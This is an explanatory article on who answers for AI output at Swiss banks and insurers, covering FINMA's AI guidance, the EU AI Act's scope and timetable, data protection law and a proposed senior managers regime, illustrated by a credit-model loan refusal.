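# Who must answer for AI output in regulated firms: FINMA guidance, the EU AI Act and Swiss data protection law

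## What is human accountability for AI output, and which rules apply to whom?

Human accountability for AI output means that a person or institution must explain what an AI system produced and bear the consequences when it is wrong. AI output is anything an AI system produces that a firm uses, such as a score, recommendation, decision, letter or piece of code. AI is already common in Swiss finance. FINMA, the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority, surveyed around 400 of the banks, insurers and other firms it supervises ("supervised institutions") and published the results in April 2025. According to a summary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' notes, roughly half already used AI and another quarter intended to within three years. Respondents had on average five applications running and nine in development.

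Suppose a woman who lives in Konstanz, just over the German border, applies to a bank in Zurich for a loan. A credit-scoring model processes her file and recommends refusal. A credit officer looks at the score and confirms the recommendation, and the bank sends her a refusal.

### Responsibility, accountability, liability and oversight

Responsibility is the duty to do a task or take a decision properly, and even a single refusal involves many tasks. The credit officer is the reviewer here, the person who checks an individual output, and must do so carefully. Someone else had to test the model before the bank relied on it, and someone has to keep the income data correct.

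Accountability is the duty to explain the result to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. The bank owes this duty to FINMA and, in some circumstances, to the applicant. A firm may also record a "named owner", one individual answerable for one AI application, but this term comes from practice, not statute.

Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation for harm. It requires a loss and a legal ground for shifting that loss onto someone else, so a bank can owe an applicant an explanation without owing her compensation.

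Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, monitor, override and stop an AI system while it is in use. Assigning someone to confirm the system's scores does not give them that ability.

A small change to the facts shows how these differ. Suppose the model mistook the applicant's monthly salary for an annual one, and the officer's screen showed only the final score. The officer followed the bank's procedure exactly, so it is hard to call the officer irresponsible. But without the income figure, the officer had no real oversight. The bank still has to account for the refusal. Whether anybody owes her compensation depends on what she lost and, if an outside vendor supplied the model, partly on the contract between the vendor and the bank.

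FINMA uses similar terms in *Governance and risk management when using artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as Guidance 08/2024. It refers to "responsibilities and accountabilities" inside the institution and "responsibilities and liability issues" in contracts with outside suppliers. FINMA doesn't define these terms, but it describes the problem behind them: AI systems act autonomously and are hard to explain, and responsibility for them is often scattered across a firm.

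### What legal force the rules have

Three bodies of rules bear most directly on the Konstanz refusal, and they differ a great deal in force.

The Federal Act on Data Protection (FADP) is a Swiss statute whose current version took effect in September 2023. It binds private firms generally, including banks. Lawmakers did not write it for AI, but the federal data protection commissioner stated in 2023 that it applies directly to data processing with AI, according to Mondaq's *FINMA guidance on governance and risk management when using AI*. In some cases, the act also lets people ask for a human to review an automated individual decision, which is one made without human involvement that has legal or similarly serious effects.

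The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". This standard wording closes the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act this summer. A German bank must therefore comply without waiting for a German statute. Switzerland is not a member state, so the Act applies to a Swiss bank only if the bank falls within its territorial scope.

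FINMA's guidance is much weaker than either, and weaker than people in the industry sometimes assume. The authority publishes three kinds of text that are easy to confuse:

- An ordinance is binding law. FINMA may issue one only where a statute authorises it to, and uses ordinances mostly for technical detail.
- A circular sets out how FINMA interprets financial market law and how it will use its discretion. According to FINMA's *Principle-based regulation*, a page on its rule-making, a circular creates no right or duty that is not already in the legislation. It does bind FINMA, so a bank can rely on it. FINMA consults the affected parties before issuing one.
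- Guidance informs supervised institutions and encourages them to look ahead. FINMA describes it as "not a supervisory tool" and as having no legal impact, and checks such texts to keep regulatory content out of them.

Guidance 08/2024 is in the last group. In *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*, the law firm CMS describes the relevant Swiss financial framework as "embodied" in the guidance, but by FINMA's own account this overstates the guidance's status.

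FINMA's guidance says that it "expects" institutions using AI to consider the effect on their risk profile and to align their governance, risk management and controls accordingly. This expectation has no legal effect itself, but it rests on existing law. FINMA's position is that financial market law, which is technology-neutral and based on general principles, already requires effective governance and risk management, and that these requirements cover the risks of AI.

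So if FINMA acted against the Zurich bank over its credit model, it would have to base the case on those older requirements, with the guidance as evidence of what it regards as adequate. A bank may lawfully organise itself differently if its arrangements satisfy the underlying law, but it would have to argue that they do to FINMA, which wrote the guidance.

### When EU law applies to a Swiss firm

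Duties under the AI Act depend on a firm's role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. In the loan case, the bank is the deployer because the credit officer works under its authority. If the bank bought the model, the vendor is the provider.

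Article 2 of the Act then settles which providers and deployers it covers. The amended wording, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, leaves a Swiss firm three ways of falling within it:

- It places an AI system on the EU market, or puts one into service there, as a provider. Where the firm has its seat makes no difference.
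- It uses AI as a deployer that has an establishment, or is located, in the Union. A subsidiary in Frankfurt would be an example.
- It is a provider or deployer outside the Union, and the output of its system "is used in the Union".

Whether the Act applies to the Zurich bank depends on the last of these, which is unclear because the Act does not define "used". On a narrow reading, the output was the recommendation, and the bank used it in Zurich, where the officer read it and clicked. On a broad reading, the bank used the output to decide whether someone in Germany gets credit, so the use extends to where the decision takes effect. CMS tells Swiss companies that the Act covers them if they generate content used in the EU, which is a fair paraphrase but does not settle the question for a loan.

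The broad reading seems better. Article 1 lists protection against harmful effects of AI "in the Union" among the Act's purposes, and Article 2 includes affected persons located there among those the Act applies to. A court could still disagree, but a bank that lends to people in Germany would be unwise to plan on the narrow reading. This reasoning does not extend to an applicant living in Zurich, even if she holds a German passport, because citizenship is irrelevant under Article 2.

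It is unclear whether a bank that built its model in-house and runs it only in Zurich is a provider as well as a deployer. Under the EU AI Act's definitions, a provider markets a system or carries out its "putting into service", which means supplying it for first use, or using it oneself, in the Union. A model that runs only in Zurich fits this definition poorly. However, Article 2 refers to providers in third countries whose output reaches the Union, so the drafters evidently meant to cover some of them. Until an authority or court settles the question, the cautious course for such a bank is to assume that it holds both roles.

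The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has its own test for which firms it covers. Under Article 3, it applies to firms that process personal data in the context of an establishment in the Union, and to firms outside the Union that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour there. One customer living in Konstanz is not enough, because the firm must have meant to serve people in the Union. According to the GDPR's recitals, a website that Germans can open is also insufficient, as is the use of a language common in the firm's own country. A website in German is therefore weak evidence that a Zurich bank meant to serve people in the Union. Offering loans in euros or aiming advertising at Konstanz would be much stronger evidence.

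The AI Act and the GDPR can both apply to the same refusal, because the AI Act, with limited exceptions, does not change the GDPR. The FADP also applies, because the bank handles the file in Switzerland. FINMA supervises the bank's organisation and risk management wherever the customer lives.

### The timetable

The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its parts begin to apply at different times. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which face the Act's heaviest requirements. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to the law firms Cooley and Lewis Silkin (2026). The Parliament and Council justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies and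 procedures for checking compliance.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Current version of the FADP takes effect |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force |
| 18 December 2024 | FINMA publishes Guidance 08/2024 |
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act's scope, definitions, first prohibitions and AI literacy duty begin to apply |
| 27 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties begin, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot |
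| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |

"Stand-alone" systems are high-risk because of their uses. Annex III to the Act lists these uses, which include credit scoring of individuals. The product-embedded group is AI in products such as medical devices and toys, and matters little to a bank.

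As of 6 December 2026, data protection law and the bank's general duties of governance and risk management apply to the Konstanz refusal. The AI literacy duty also applies if the AI Act covers the bank. The Act's detailed requirements on human oversight do not yet apply.

According to the recitals to the Omnibus, providers and deployers must themselves take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. They no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. Cooley describes the amended duty as one under which the Commission and member states "support and facilitate" firms' efforts. That wording could suggest that firms have no duty left, but Cooley adds that the substance of the obligation remains.

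Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to the operator of a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the December 2027 deadline only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A bank could in principle run a 2026 credit model for years without meeting the high-risk duties. This exemption is probably of limited use, because banks rebuild and recalibrate scoring models as the economy changes, and sooner or later one of those revisions will be significant.

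If the Zurich bank's model has only ever run in Switzerland, it may not clearly qualify for the exemption, which depends on the same EU-centred notions of marketing and putting into service.

### The Swiss law still to come

Switzerland has no general AI statute. CMS describes three options the government considered: continuing to regulate sector by sector, ratifying the Council of Europe's convention on AI, or aligning Swiss law with the EU AI Act. The convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, obliges states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or others use AI. On 12 February 2025 the government chose to ratify the convention and make the necessary amendments to Swiss law, as it announced in the Swiss Federal Council's *AI regulation* (2025). Federal Councillor Albert Rösti signed the convention in Strasbourg on 27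 March 2025, according to the Bern University of Applied Sciences article *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*.

Signing the convention changed nothing for banks by itself, because Switzerland still has to write it into its own law, and that work has been delayed. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* set out the earlier plan, which was to have a bill ready for public consultation by the end of 2026. On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of an interim progress report. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page that the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) published the same day, gives the new date as spring 2027. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* also reported that date. A consultation comes before the government sends a bill to Parliament, so binding rules are some way off even if the new date holds.

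The draft is to contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. OFCOM says amendments should be as sector-specific as possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights. The government is also preparing non-binding measures alongside the bill, and OFCOM has published a guide to help associations and companies draft voluntary codes of conduct.

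The effect on private banks is uncertain. The convention is aimed mainly at public authorities, and CMS sees little direct effect on private companies except where a fundamental right such as privacy also applies between private parties. Amendments to particular statutes could affect them more. CMS mentions employment and product liability law, and thinks FINMA's guidance and circulars could also change.

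## What does FINMA expect of a bank or insurer that uses AI?

FINMA set out its expectations on AI in November 2023, a year before it issued Guidance 08/2024. They appeared in the Risk Monitor, its annual report on the main risks facing supervised institutions and the focus of its supervision (FINMA, *Risk monitor*). The chapter on AI, available separately as FINMA's *Artificial intelligence in the Swiss financial market* (2023), has one sentence on who is responsible for AI-assisted decisions: "The responsibility for decisions cannot be delegated to AI or third parties."

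"Responsibility" in that sentence means something close to accountability. A bank may give a task to a model or a vendor, but the bank must answer for the result, not the model or vendor. FINMA does not specify which person inside the bank must do so.

### The four areas of the 2023 Risk Monitor

FINMA groups its expectations into four areas, starting with governance and responsibility. It notes that staff increasingly base decisions on AI results and that some applications make decisions on their own. Because the results are also harder to understand, it is harder to control the application and to determine who is responsible for what it does. Errors can then go unnoticed, and responsibilities can become unclear. FINMA sees the greatest danger in complex, company-wide processes where the firm lacks sufficient in-house expertise.

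The Konstanz refusal shows how this happens. The model mistook a monthly salary for an annual one. The data team can say that the payslip was correct, the developers can say that the model passed its tests, and the credit officer can say that the screen showed only a score. All of them may be right, but the applicant still has no loan. In *Intelligence artificielle*, a commentary on Swiss banking law, Caballero Cuevas (2024) likewise lists the difficulty of assigning clear responsibility for AI errors among the problems banks face.

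FINMA's answer in 2023 was that firms must define clear roles, responsibilities and risk management processes, and that everyone involved must have sufficient expertise in AI. The other three areas concern the application itself:

- Robustness and reliability. Unrepresentative data can mislead a model, and a model that keeps optimising itself can drift in the wrong direction. FINMA cites the Harvard Business Review for the finding that most algorithms for predicting Covid-19 failed. Firms must make sure that results are accurate enough, and must keep data, models and results open to critical questioning.
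- Transparency and explicability. With a vast number of parameters, it is often impossible to isolate what any one of them contributed. An insurer might then be unable to explain a premium to the customer who pays it. Firms must make results explicable and be open about their use of AI, to a degree that depends on the recipient, the relevance of the application and its place in the process.
- Non-discrimination. Where a firm has too little data on a group of people, the model may produce wrong results for that group, for example in lending or insurance pricing. Firms must avoid unjustified discrimination.

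### From inspections to guidance

FINMA began inspecting firms on site in the fourth quarter of 2023, choosing those that used AI extensively or in areas relevant to supervision. FINMA's Annual Report for 2023 also mentions a closer look at early applications in asset management, transaction monitoring and liquidity management. Most of the firms that FINMA talked to did not consider the risks fundamentally new and were handling them through their existing risk management. Many were experimenting in areas of limited risk, and few aimed for full automation.

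When FINMA published Guidance 08/2024, it reported in its press release that most institutions were at an early stage and still building their governance and risk management structures (FINMA (2024)).

In 2023 FINMA repeatedly wrote "must". In its 2024 guidance, it mostly reported, under each of seven headings, what it had "observed" and "assessed" at firms. A compliance officer therefore has to infer FINMA's expectations from what it checked in 2024, and can reasonably assume that it will check the same things again. The law firm Goldblum's *FINMA AI Guidance* (2026) similarly describes the text as shaping how supervisors judge a firm's readiness. According to Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence in fintech*, a supervised firm also bears the burden of proving that its arrangements are adequate, because supervision is based on principles rather than a checklist.

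### Which applications need the most attention

FINMA expects a firm's effort on each AI application to reflect the firm's size, complexity, structure and risk profile. The effort should also reflect the application's materiality, meaning how much it matters, and the probability that its risks will materialise. FINMA gives non-exhaustive lists of possible factors for both in a footnote. The right-hand column below illustrates how these factors apply to the Zurich bank's credit model.

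| FINMA's factor | The credit model |
|---|---|
| **Materiality** | |
| Significance for compliance with financial market law | High if the bank relies on the score to meet its own lending controls |
| Financial impact on the firm, and relevance of the product to it | High, if lending is a core business |
| Legal and reputational risks | Unjustified refusals, possible discrimination |
| Number and type of clients affected | Every private applicant |
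| Importance of the product to clients, and consequences of errors or failure | A wrong refusal can cost someone a home or a car |
| **Probability** | |
| Complexity, including explainability and predictability | Depends on the model; the officer sees only a score |
| Type and amount of data | Personal data, partly from scanned documents |
| Unsuitable development or monitoring processes | Nobody checks whether income is monthly or annual |
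| Degree of autonomy and process integration | An officer confirms each result, which lowers the risk on paper |
| Dynamics, such as short calibration cycles | Higher if the bank recalibrates often |
| Linkage of several models | Higher if one model reads payslips and another scores them |
| Potential for attacks or failures | Higher if a vendor runs the model |

A tool that summarises internal meetings would rate low on most of these rows, so the bank could reasonably spend far less on controlling it.

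FINMA considers the risk of an AI application to depend on how complex, adaptive and autonomous it is, where the firm uses it and how deeply it is built into a process, so it does not treat AI as high-risk in itself. Risks tend to be higher, according to FINMA, when a firm uses AI to comply with supervisory law or to perform critical functions, or when the results strongly affect customers or employees. But FINMA leaves the criteria for classification to the firm, whereas EU lawmakers listed the high-risk uses themselves in the AI Act. FINMA's approach fits the rules to each firm but also gives firms a reason to understate the risk of their own applications. As a check, FINMA looks at the classifications, and it found that some firms had no consistent criteria for them.

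### The seven headings of Guidance 08/2024

#### Governance

FINMA observed that firms concentrated on data protection and paid less attention to model risks, such as incorrect, biased or unstable results. Departments often developed AI separately, which made it hard to apply consistent standards and to assign responsibilities clearly to employees with the right skills and experience. Some firms had trouble finding out whether products they had bought contained AI.

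FINMA assessed whether firms with many or significant AI applications had a system of AI governance. It looked for a central inventory with risk classes and resulting measures, rules on model testing, supporting system controls, documentation standards and broad training. It also looked for defined responsibilities and accountabilities for developing, implementing, monitoring and using AI. Where a firm had outsourced the work, FINMA looked for additional controls and contract clauses.

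Those four activities will usually fall to different people. At the Zurich bank, data scientists might develop the credit model, the IT department implement it, a risk team monitor it and credit officers use it. The bank can write down these roles quickly, but the handovers are harder to get right, because the salary error arose between the people who supplied the data and the people who built the model.

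#### Inventory and risk classification

An inventory is a list of a firm's AI applications. FINMA observed that some firms defined AI narrowly to focus on risks they considered larger or newer. Many struggled to make the list complete, because AI use is spread across the organisation and anyone can now open a generative AI tool.

FINMA assessed whether firms defined AI broadly enough, because traditional applications can present similar risks and firms must treat the same risks in the same way. It refers firms to the OECD's approach. A bank cannot leave an old statistical scoring model out of its AI inventory just because the model wasn't called AI when the bank bought it. FINMA also checked whether firms had a complete inventory with a risk class for each application.

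For staff, this means that a central person or team keeps the list of AI uses and everyone else reports theirs for inclusion. If a credit officer pastes an applicant's file into a chatbot to draft the refusal letter without reporting it, that use is not on the list and no one has accepted responsibility for it.

#### Data quality

Some firms had set no requirements or controls for the quality of the data used by their AI applications. FINMA regards this as a serious gap because data quality often matters more than the choice of model. Data may be wrong, incomplete, outdated or unrepresentative, and historical data may carry an old bias into new forecasts. A firm that buys a finished product often has no influence on or knowledge of the underlying data, which increases the risk that it unknowingly uses deliberately manipulated data.

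FINMA assessed whether internal rules ensured that data was complete, correct and intact, and that access to it was secure. In the loan case, such a rule would make someone responsible for ensuring that "income" means the same thing in every file.

#### Tests and ongoing monitoring

FINMA found weaknesses in how some firms chose performance indicators, tested their applications and monitored them afterwards. It assessed whether firms scheduled tests for accuracy, robustness, stability and, if necessary, bias. It also assessed whether firms had decided in advance how to measure success, and whether experts in the relevant field, such as lending for a credit model, had supplied the test questions and expected answers. Without these safeguards, developers could judge their own work by tests they wrote after seeing the results.

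The guidance describes several kinds of test. In backtesting, a firm runs the model on past cases whose outcome it knows. A sensitivity analysis or stress test shows how the model behaves in borderline cases. In adversarial testing, the firm deliberately feeds the model incorrect input. It can also compare the model with a simpler one. Swapping monthly and annual salaries in an adversarial test might well have exposed the Zurich bank's problem before any customer encountered it. The more important and complex an application is, and the less the firm knows about how it works, the more weight FINMA gives to testing it before launch, after changes and continuously.

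Once an AI application was in use, FINMA looked for thresholds or other checks on output quality, a way of handling exceptions, and monitoring for "data drift", a change in the incoming data that can make a model unsuitable.

FINMA also expects firms to analyse cases in which users ignored or changed the output, because such corrections can reveal weaknesses in the application. If credit officers at the Zurich bank overrode the model mainly for applicants with foreign payslips, the risk team would know to examine how the model handles those applications. This analysis works only if the system records overrides and the officers give reasons for them. A very low override rate is hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the model is excellent or that the officers have stopped reading the files.

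#### Documentation

Some firms had no central documentation requirements, and some existing documents lacked detail or did not suit their readers. For material applications, FINMA assessed whether the documents covered the application's purpose, data selection and preparation, model choice, performance measures, assumptions, limitations, tests, controls and fallback solutions. It also assessed whether the firm had justified and reviewed its chosen risk category.

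The remark about readers deserves more attention than it usually gets. An auditor may need a long technical file, but the credit officer needs half a page on the model's limits, including the kinds of income it handles badly.

#### Explainability

FINMA observed that people often could not understand, explain or reproduce the results of AI applications, and so could not assess them critically. It examined explainability more closely where a firm had to justify decisions to investors, clients, employees, the supervisory authority or the audit firm.

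FINMA describes the standard as understanding the drivers of an application "or the behaviour under different conditions", so that someone can judge whether results are plausible and robust. This is fairly modest, because a bank that cannot trace every calculation inside a model can still show how the score changes when income doubles or a debt disappears. For the Konstanz applicant, this would be enough to show that the model had used about a twelfth of her real income, if someone at the bank checked.

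#### Independent review

Firms did not always separate the people who developed an application from those who reviewed it, and only a few had qualified staff independently review the whole development process. For material applications, FINMA assessed whether reviewers gave an objective, informed and unbiased opinion on the appropriateness and reliability of the process, and whether developers took the results into account.

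An independent review covers the model and how the firm built it, while the credit officer checks one output at a time. A bank that has a person confirm every refusal may therefore still not have had an independent review.

#### What the guidance leaves out

FINMA's Guidance 08/2024 does not require a person to approve individual outputs. Mondaq's article calls human oversight "non-negotiable", but the guidance does not use the term. It treats the degree of autonomy as one factor that makes risks more likely, and leaves the firm to respond with suitable controls. Under the guidance, the Zurich bank could refuse loans fully automatically if it tested, monitored and could explain the model well enough. Any right the applicant has to a human review of her case would have to come from data protection law.

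The guidance also gives less emphasis to two points that FINMA made in 2023. It lists bias as one of several model risks but has no separate heading for discrimination. It does not repeat that customers cannot fully assess the risks unless they know that a firm is using AI. The guidance does not withdraw either point, so a careful firm would read it together with the 2023 text.

### Does the guidance require a named individual?

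FINMA Guidance 08/2024 refers to defined responsibilities and accountabilities, and to the difficulty of assigning responsibilities to employees with the appropriate skills and experience. It does not mention committees, and it contains no rule on how many people may share a responsibility. Some law firms go beyond the text when they tell clients that it requires responsibility for AI to rest with an individual and not merely with a committee.

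The reference to skilled employees gives the reading some support, because it suggests that FINMA has people in mind and not just departments. But the reference appears in a description of what firms found challenging, and three qualified analysts who jointly monitor a model would fit it as well as one would.

The rule could come from the older organisational duties on which the guidance rests. Private's *Risikoappetit der Banken* (2026), an article in a Swiss finance magazine on how much risk banks accept, cites two FINMA circulars, on corporate governance at banks (2017/1) and on their operational risks (2023/1). It concludes from them that the board of directors is responsible for regulating, setting up and monitoring a bank's risk management. This supports part of the law firms' reading. A bank's leadership cannot treat the credit model as a technical matter for the IT department, and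 somebody must set up and monitor the controls. However, the clearest assignment of responsibility in these circulars is to the board as a group, not to one person. The circulars are also addressed to banks, so an insurer would need to look at its own rules.

There is also evidence against the reading. In *International affairs*, a chapter of its annual reporting, FINMA says that the International Monetary Fund reviewed the Swiss financial system and recommended introducing a senior managers regime, which requires banks to record which senior person is responsible for which decisions. The IMF would be unlikely to have recommended this if Swiss law already imposed such a general duty. It would be odd for FINMA to have created a stricter version, for AI alone, in non-binding guidance.

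Naming one person is still a sensible way to meet FINMA's expectation of clear responsibilities, though a firm that chooses another way has not broken a rule. A committee can approve a credit model at its monthly meeting, but it will not notice if refusals double before the next one. A bank that relies on a committee would have to show FINMA who acts between meetings, and the easiest way to do that is to name someone.

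### How many firms this concerns

According to Finance Magnates' *50% of Swiss Financial Firms Use AI*, 187 of the institutions in FINMA's April 2025 survey, or about 47%, were using AI. They were 100 banks and securities firms, 75 insurers and insurance intermediaries, and 12 others, including fund managers and operators of market infrastructure. FINMA wanted to track the spread of AI along with firms' governance and risk management, so that it could supervise according to risk. Its stated principle is "same business, same risks, same rules".

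If firms launched everything they were developing at the time of the survey, the average inventory would grow from five entries to fourteen, and each entry needs a risk class and people responsible for it. The current figures are probably higher, because the survey is more than a year and a half old and more firms were planning to start.

Dependence on suppliers makes the task harder. FINMA found that a firm may not know what data or method a purchased product uses, or even whether it contains AI. According to Mondaq's article, around 91% of AI users rely on external providers. If that figure is roughly right, these problems are the norm, but it is worth checking against FINMA's own release before anyone bases a policy on it.

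Some firms may also have less choice about using AI than the guidance suggests. *Vom Risikofaktor zum Rettungsanker*, a comment by the law firm Kellerhals Carrard on FINMA's Guidance 02/2026 on fraud, argues that FINMA now describes a level of fraud detection that firms can hardly reach without more intelligent systems. If the law firm's interpretation is correct, a bank could in practice have to use AI to detect fraud while remaining accountable for whatever the AI misses.

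### AI agents and the 2026 Risk Monitor

In 2023, few of the firms that FINMA spoke to were aiming at full automation, but the Risk Monitor of 2 December 2026 describes firms beginning to use AI agents. These carry out a series of actions, often in other software, without approval at each step. FINMA had already warned banks and insurers in August about the growing risks of AI and cyberattacks, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Swiss financial regulator warns over rising cyberattacks and AI risks* (2026).

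AI is not one of the eight main risks in the new Risk Monitor. A Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *瑞士金融监管局警示自主人工智能给金融业带来新风险* (2026), lists them as property and mortgages, other credit, liquidity and funding, money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions, outsourcing, cyberattacks, and information and communication technology. AI is relevant to several of these. According to the same report, the dangers FINMA associates with AI include data leaks and wrong decisions.

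The most specific statement on agents comes from Marianne Bourgoz, who heads FINMA's division for integrated risk expertise. Inside IT's *Finma warnt den Finanzplatz vor KI-Risiken* (2026) reports her warning that agents could in future reach sensitive data, applications and business processes and carry out tasks there, giving attackers new points of entry. EconoTimes' short article *FINMA Urges Stronger Controls for Autonomous AI in Swiss Finance* (2026) reports that FINMA wants firms to strengthen governance, control what agents can access and monitor what they do, and that the regulator is examining when a person should review an agent's actions. The article also reports a warning that AI systems may overlook money laundering or cyber threats. It doesn't quote FINMA, and its closing line about keeping human accountability central reads like the outlet's own summary, so the article is weaker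 evidence than Bourgoz's remarks. Both articles present agents' access as a central concern.

Monitoring AI agents will be hard for firms that already miss cyberattacks. According to Netzwoche's *Finma rechnet mit steigenden Cyberrisiken für den Finanzsektor* (2026), several institutions noticed an attack only when business partners or customers told them about it. FINMA also repeated that an institution always remains responsible for the tasks it outsources, and must know its dependencies, monitor its providers and prepare for disruptions. This position now extends to shared AI services.

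Guidance 08/2024 still applies to AI agents, although it does not mention them. An agent would score high on several factors that the guidance lists as making risks more likely, namely autonomy, integration into processes and the linking of several models. It also belongs in the inventory like any other application, with people responsible for developing, implementing, monitoring and using it.

However, one part of the guidance fits agents badly. Suppose the Zurich bank replaces its procedure with an agent that collects the payslips, obtains the score and sends the refusal. No credit officer would then be there to ignore or change an output, so the bank would lose the record of corrections that FINMA expects it to analyse. It would have to create a substitute, such as having staff re-examine a sample of refusals. Responsibility would also shift earlier in the process. The people with most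 influence over the Konstanz refusal would be those who decided which systems the agent could enter, what it could do there without approval, and which events should make it stop.

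## Which named people answer to the supervisor?

FINMA grants a banking licence to the bank, not to the people who run it. If the Zurich bank's credit model misjudges applicants on a large scale, FINMA will turn to the bank first. But to get and keep its licence under the Banking Act, the bank must have directors and top executives who have a good reputation and offer a guarantee of proper business conduct (*Gewähr* in German).

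Other laws also affect individuals, separately from FINMA's powers over them. Prosecutors can fine people for certain breaches of the FADP, shareholders can sue directors, and the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent staff.

### What FINMA must show before it acts against a person

The guarantee requires fitness, meaning the professional qualifications for the post, and propriety, meaning personal integrity. FINMA checks both before someone takes office. According to EFD's *Änderung des Bankengesetzes* (2026), the Federal Department of Finance's explanatory report on a planned revision of the Banking Act, FINMA does not expect every director to have every skill, but the board as a whole must have the skills it needs. The test does not expressly require AI expertise, but a bank that relies mainly on models for its lending decisions would struggle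 to defend a board with no member able to question those models.

FINMA can reassess a person later, for example after an auditor's finding or a large loss. If it concludes that a manager no longer offers the guarantee, it orders the bank to remove the manager. A lack of the necessary competence is sufficient grounds, even if FINMA approved the appointment, and FINMA does not have to prove a serious breach of the law.

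Under Article 33 of the Financial Market Supervision Act, FINMA can ban a person from the profession, which excludes them from management positions at supervised institutions for up to five years. It must first establish a serious breach of supervisory law and identify that person as responsible for it.

One mistaken loan refusal would hardly justify removing or banning a manager. Suppose instead that the model had misread foreign payslips for a year and a half, and that the risk team had twice warned the head of private lending. FINMA might have her removed on the ground that a competent manager would have reacted. To ban her, it would have to show that the bank had seriously breached a supervisory duty, such as the duty to monitor and limit its risks, and that she was responsible for the breach. She could reply that a committee including the head of risk had approved the model, and that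 the whole executive board had seen the same warnings.

Private (2025) describes how decision-makers can hide behind a committee's collective authority, which makes it difficult to establish afterwards who was responsible for a decision and who knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. The usual example is Credit Suisse, the large bank that collapsed in March 2023. FINMA found governance failings there for years, including unclear responsibilities, and its repeated warnings did not resolve them for good. EFD reports that, in FINMA's wider experience, good governance often fails because banks have not clearly assigned responsibilities or because management does not insist on them.

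### The proposed senior managers regime

The Swiss government wants to make such replies harder to give. From 12 August to 19 November 2026, it consulted on revising the Banking Act. The revision would introduce a senior managers regime for banks with 250 or more employees, as the Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026) announced. It is not yet law. According to CMS, the government intends to send a bill to Parliament in 2027, and the changes could take effect in early 2029 at the earliest.

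The threshold is set in full-time equivalents, and most Swiss banks fall below it. The government had originally planned to include every bank, as the International Monetary Fund had advised. *The Federal Council's parameters for amendments to the Banking Act* (Federal Department of Finance, 2025) gives one reason for that plan, which is that top executives could otherwise escape the regime by changing banks. The department now considers the cost disproportionate for small banks, where it is easier to see who is responsible for what. FINMA could still bring in a smaller bank case by case, particularly one with weak governance.

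A new duty of care would require senior people at banks of every size to ensure that, within their own areas, the bank complies with the law and its internal rules.

#### Who falls under the regime

Swiss texts call the people who must offer the guarantee *Gewährspersonen*. "Approved persons" is a workable English equivalent, because FINMA has to approve them before they start. Article 3c of the draft, *Bundesgesetz über die Banken und Sparkassen* (2026), keeps directors and executives in this group. At banks above the threshold, it adds the heads of these areas:

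- internal audit
- risk control
- compliance
- operations
- finance
- information and communication technology (ICT)
- significant business units
- other central functions

Under the government's plans, a business unit would be significant if it contributed at least 10% of the bank's gross income. Each bank would identify its own "other central functions", and FINMA could correct the choice. EFD's examples include the treasury, smaller units with a large influence on risk, and temporary functions such as one set up to replace the core banking system. At UBS, which has more than 100,000 staff, people who report directly to a member of the group executive board would in principle need approval too.

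#### What the documents contain

Article 3d requires two documents. The first is an overview of the bank's areas and functions, their tasks, and the approved person assigned to each task. The second is a signed declaration in which each approved person confirms that they are responsible for performing their assigned tasks.

The government's press release describes a document that defines who is responsible for which decisions, but the draft article refers less precisely to areas, functions and tasks. An entry that names the head of risk control does not show who approved an AI credit model or who may switch it off. The Federal Council could still add that detail, because it would set the contents of both documents by ordinance, including a list of tasks for each head.

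Neither Articles 3c and 3d nor EFD's notes on them mention AI or automated decisions. The closest entry is ICT. The example of the core banking system suggests that a bank could also treat a large AI programme as a temporary central function with its own approved head, but it is not required to.

The two articles apply to banks but not to insurers, whose senior people must offer a similar guarantee under the Insurance Supervision Act. The same package would also amend the Financial Market Supervision Act, which covers all supervised institutions, so an insurer's managers could face tougher measures from FINMA without having signed a declaration.

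### What would follow a breach

The draft would change most of the measures available against individuals:

| Measure | Present law | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from post, on FINMA's order | Person no longer offers the guarantee; no serious breach needed | Heads of key functions at larger banks also need to offer the guarantee |
| Ban from the profession, by FINMA | Serious breach of supervisory law; up to five years | Serious breach of internal rules relevant to supervision also counts; permanent ban possible for repeat cases |
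| Confiscation of gains, by FINMA | Firms and people in management positions | All employees who profited, or avoided a loss, through a serious breach |
| Pay cuts or discipline, by the bank | Largely a matter for the bank | Bank must act when an approved person breaches the duty of care |

Suppose the Zurich bank's own policy forbids launching a credit model without an independent review, and the head of lending launches one anyway. At present, FINMA would have to show that this seriously breached supervisory law before it could impose a ban. Under the draft, a serious breach of the bank's policy could support a ban, provided that the policy was relevant to supervision. This would give managers a reason to read AI policies carefully before approving them, and perhaps to keep those policies vague.

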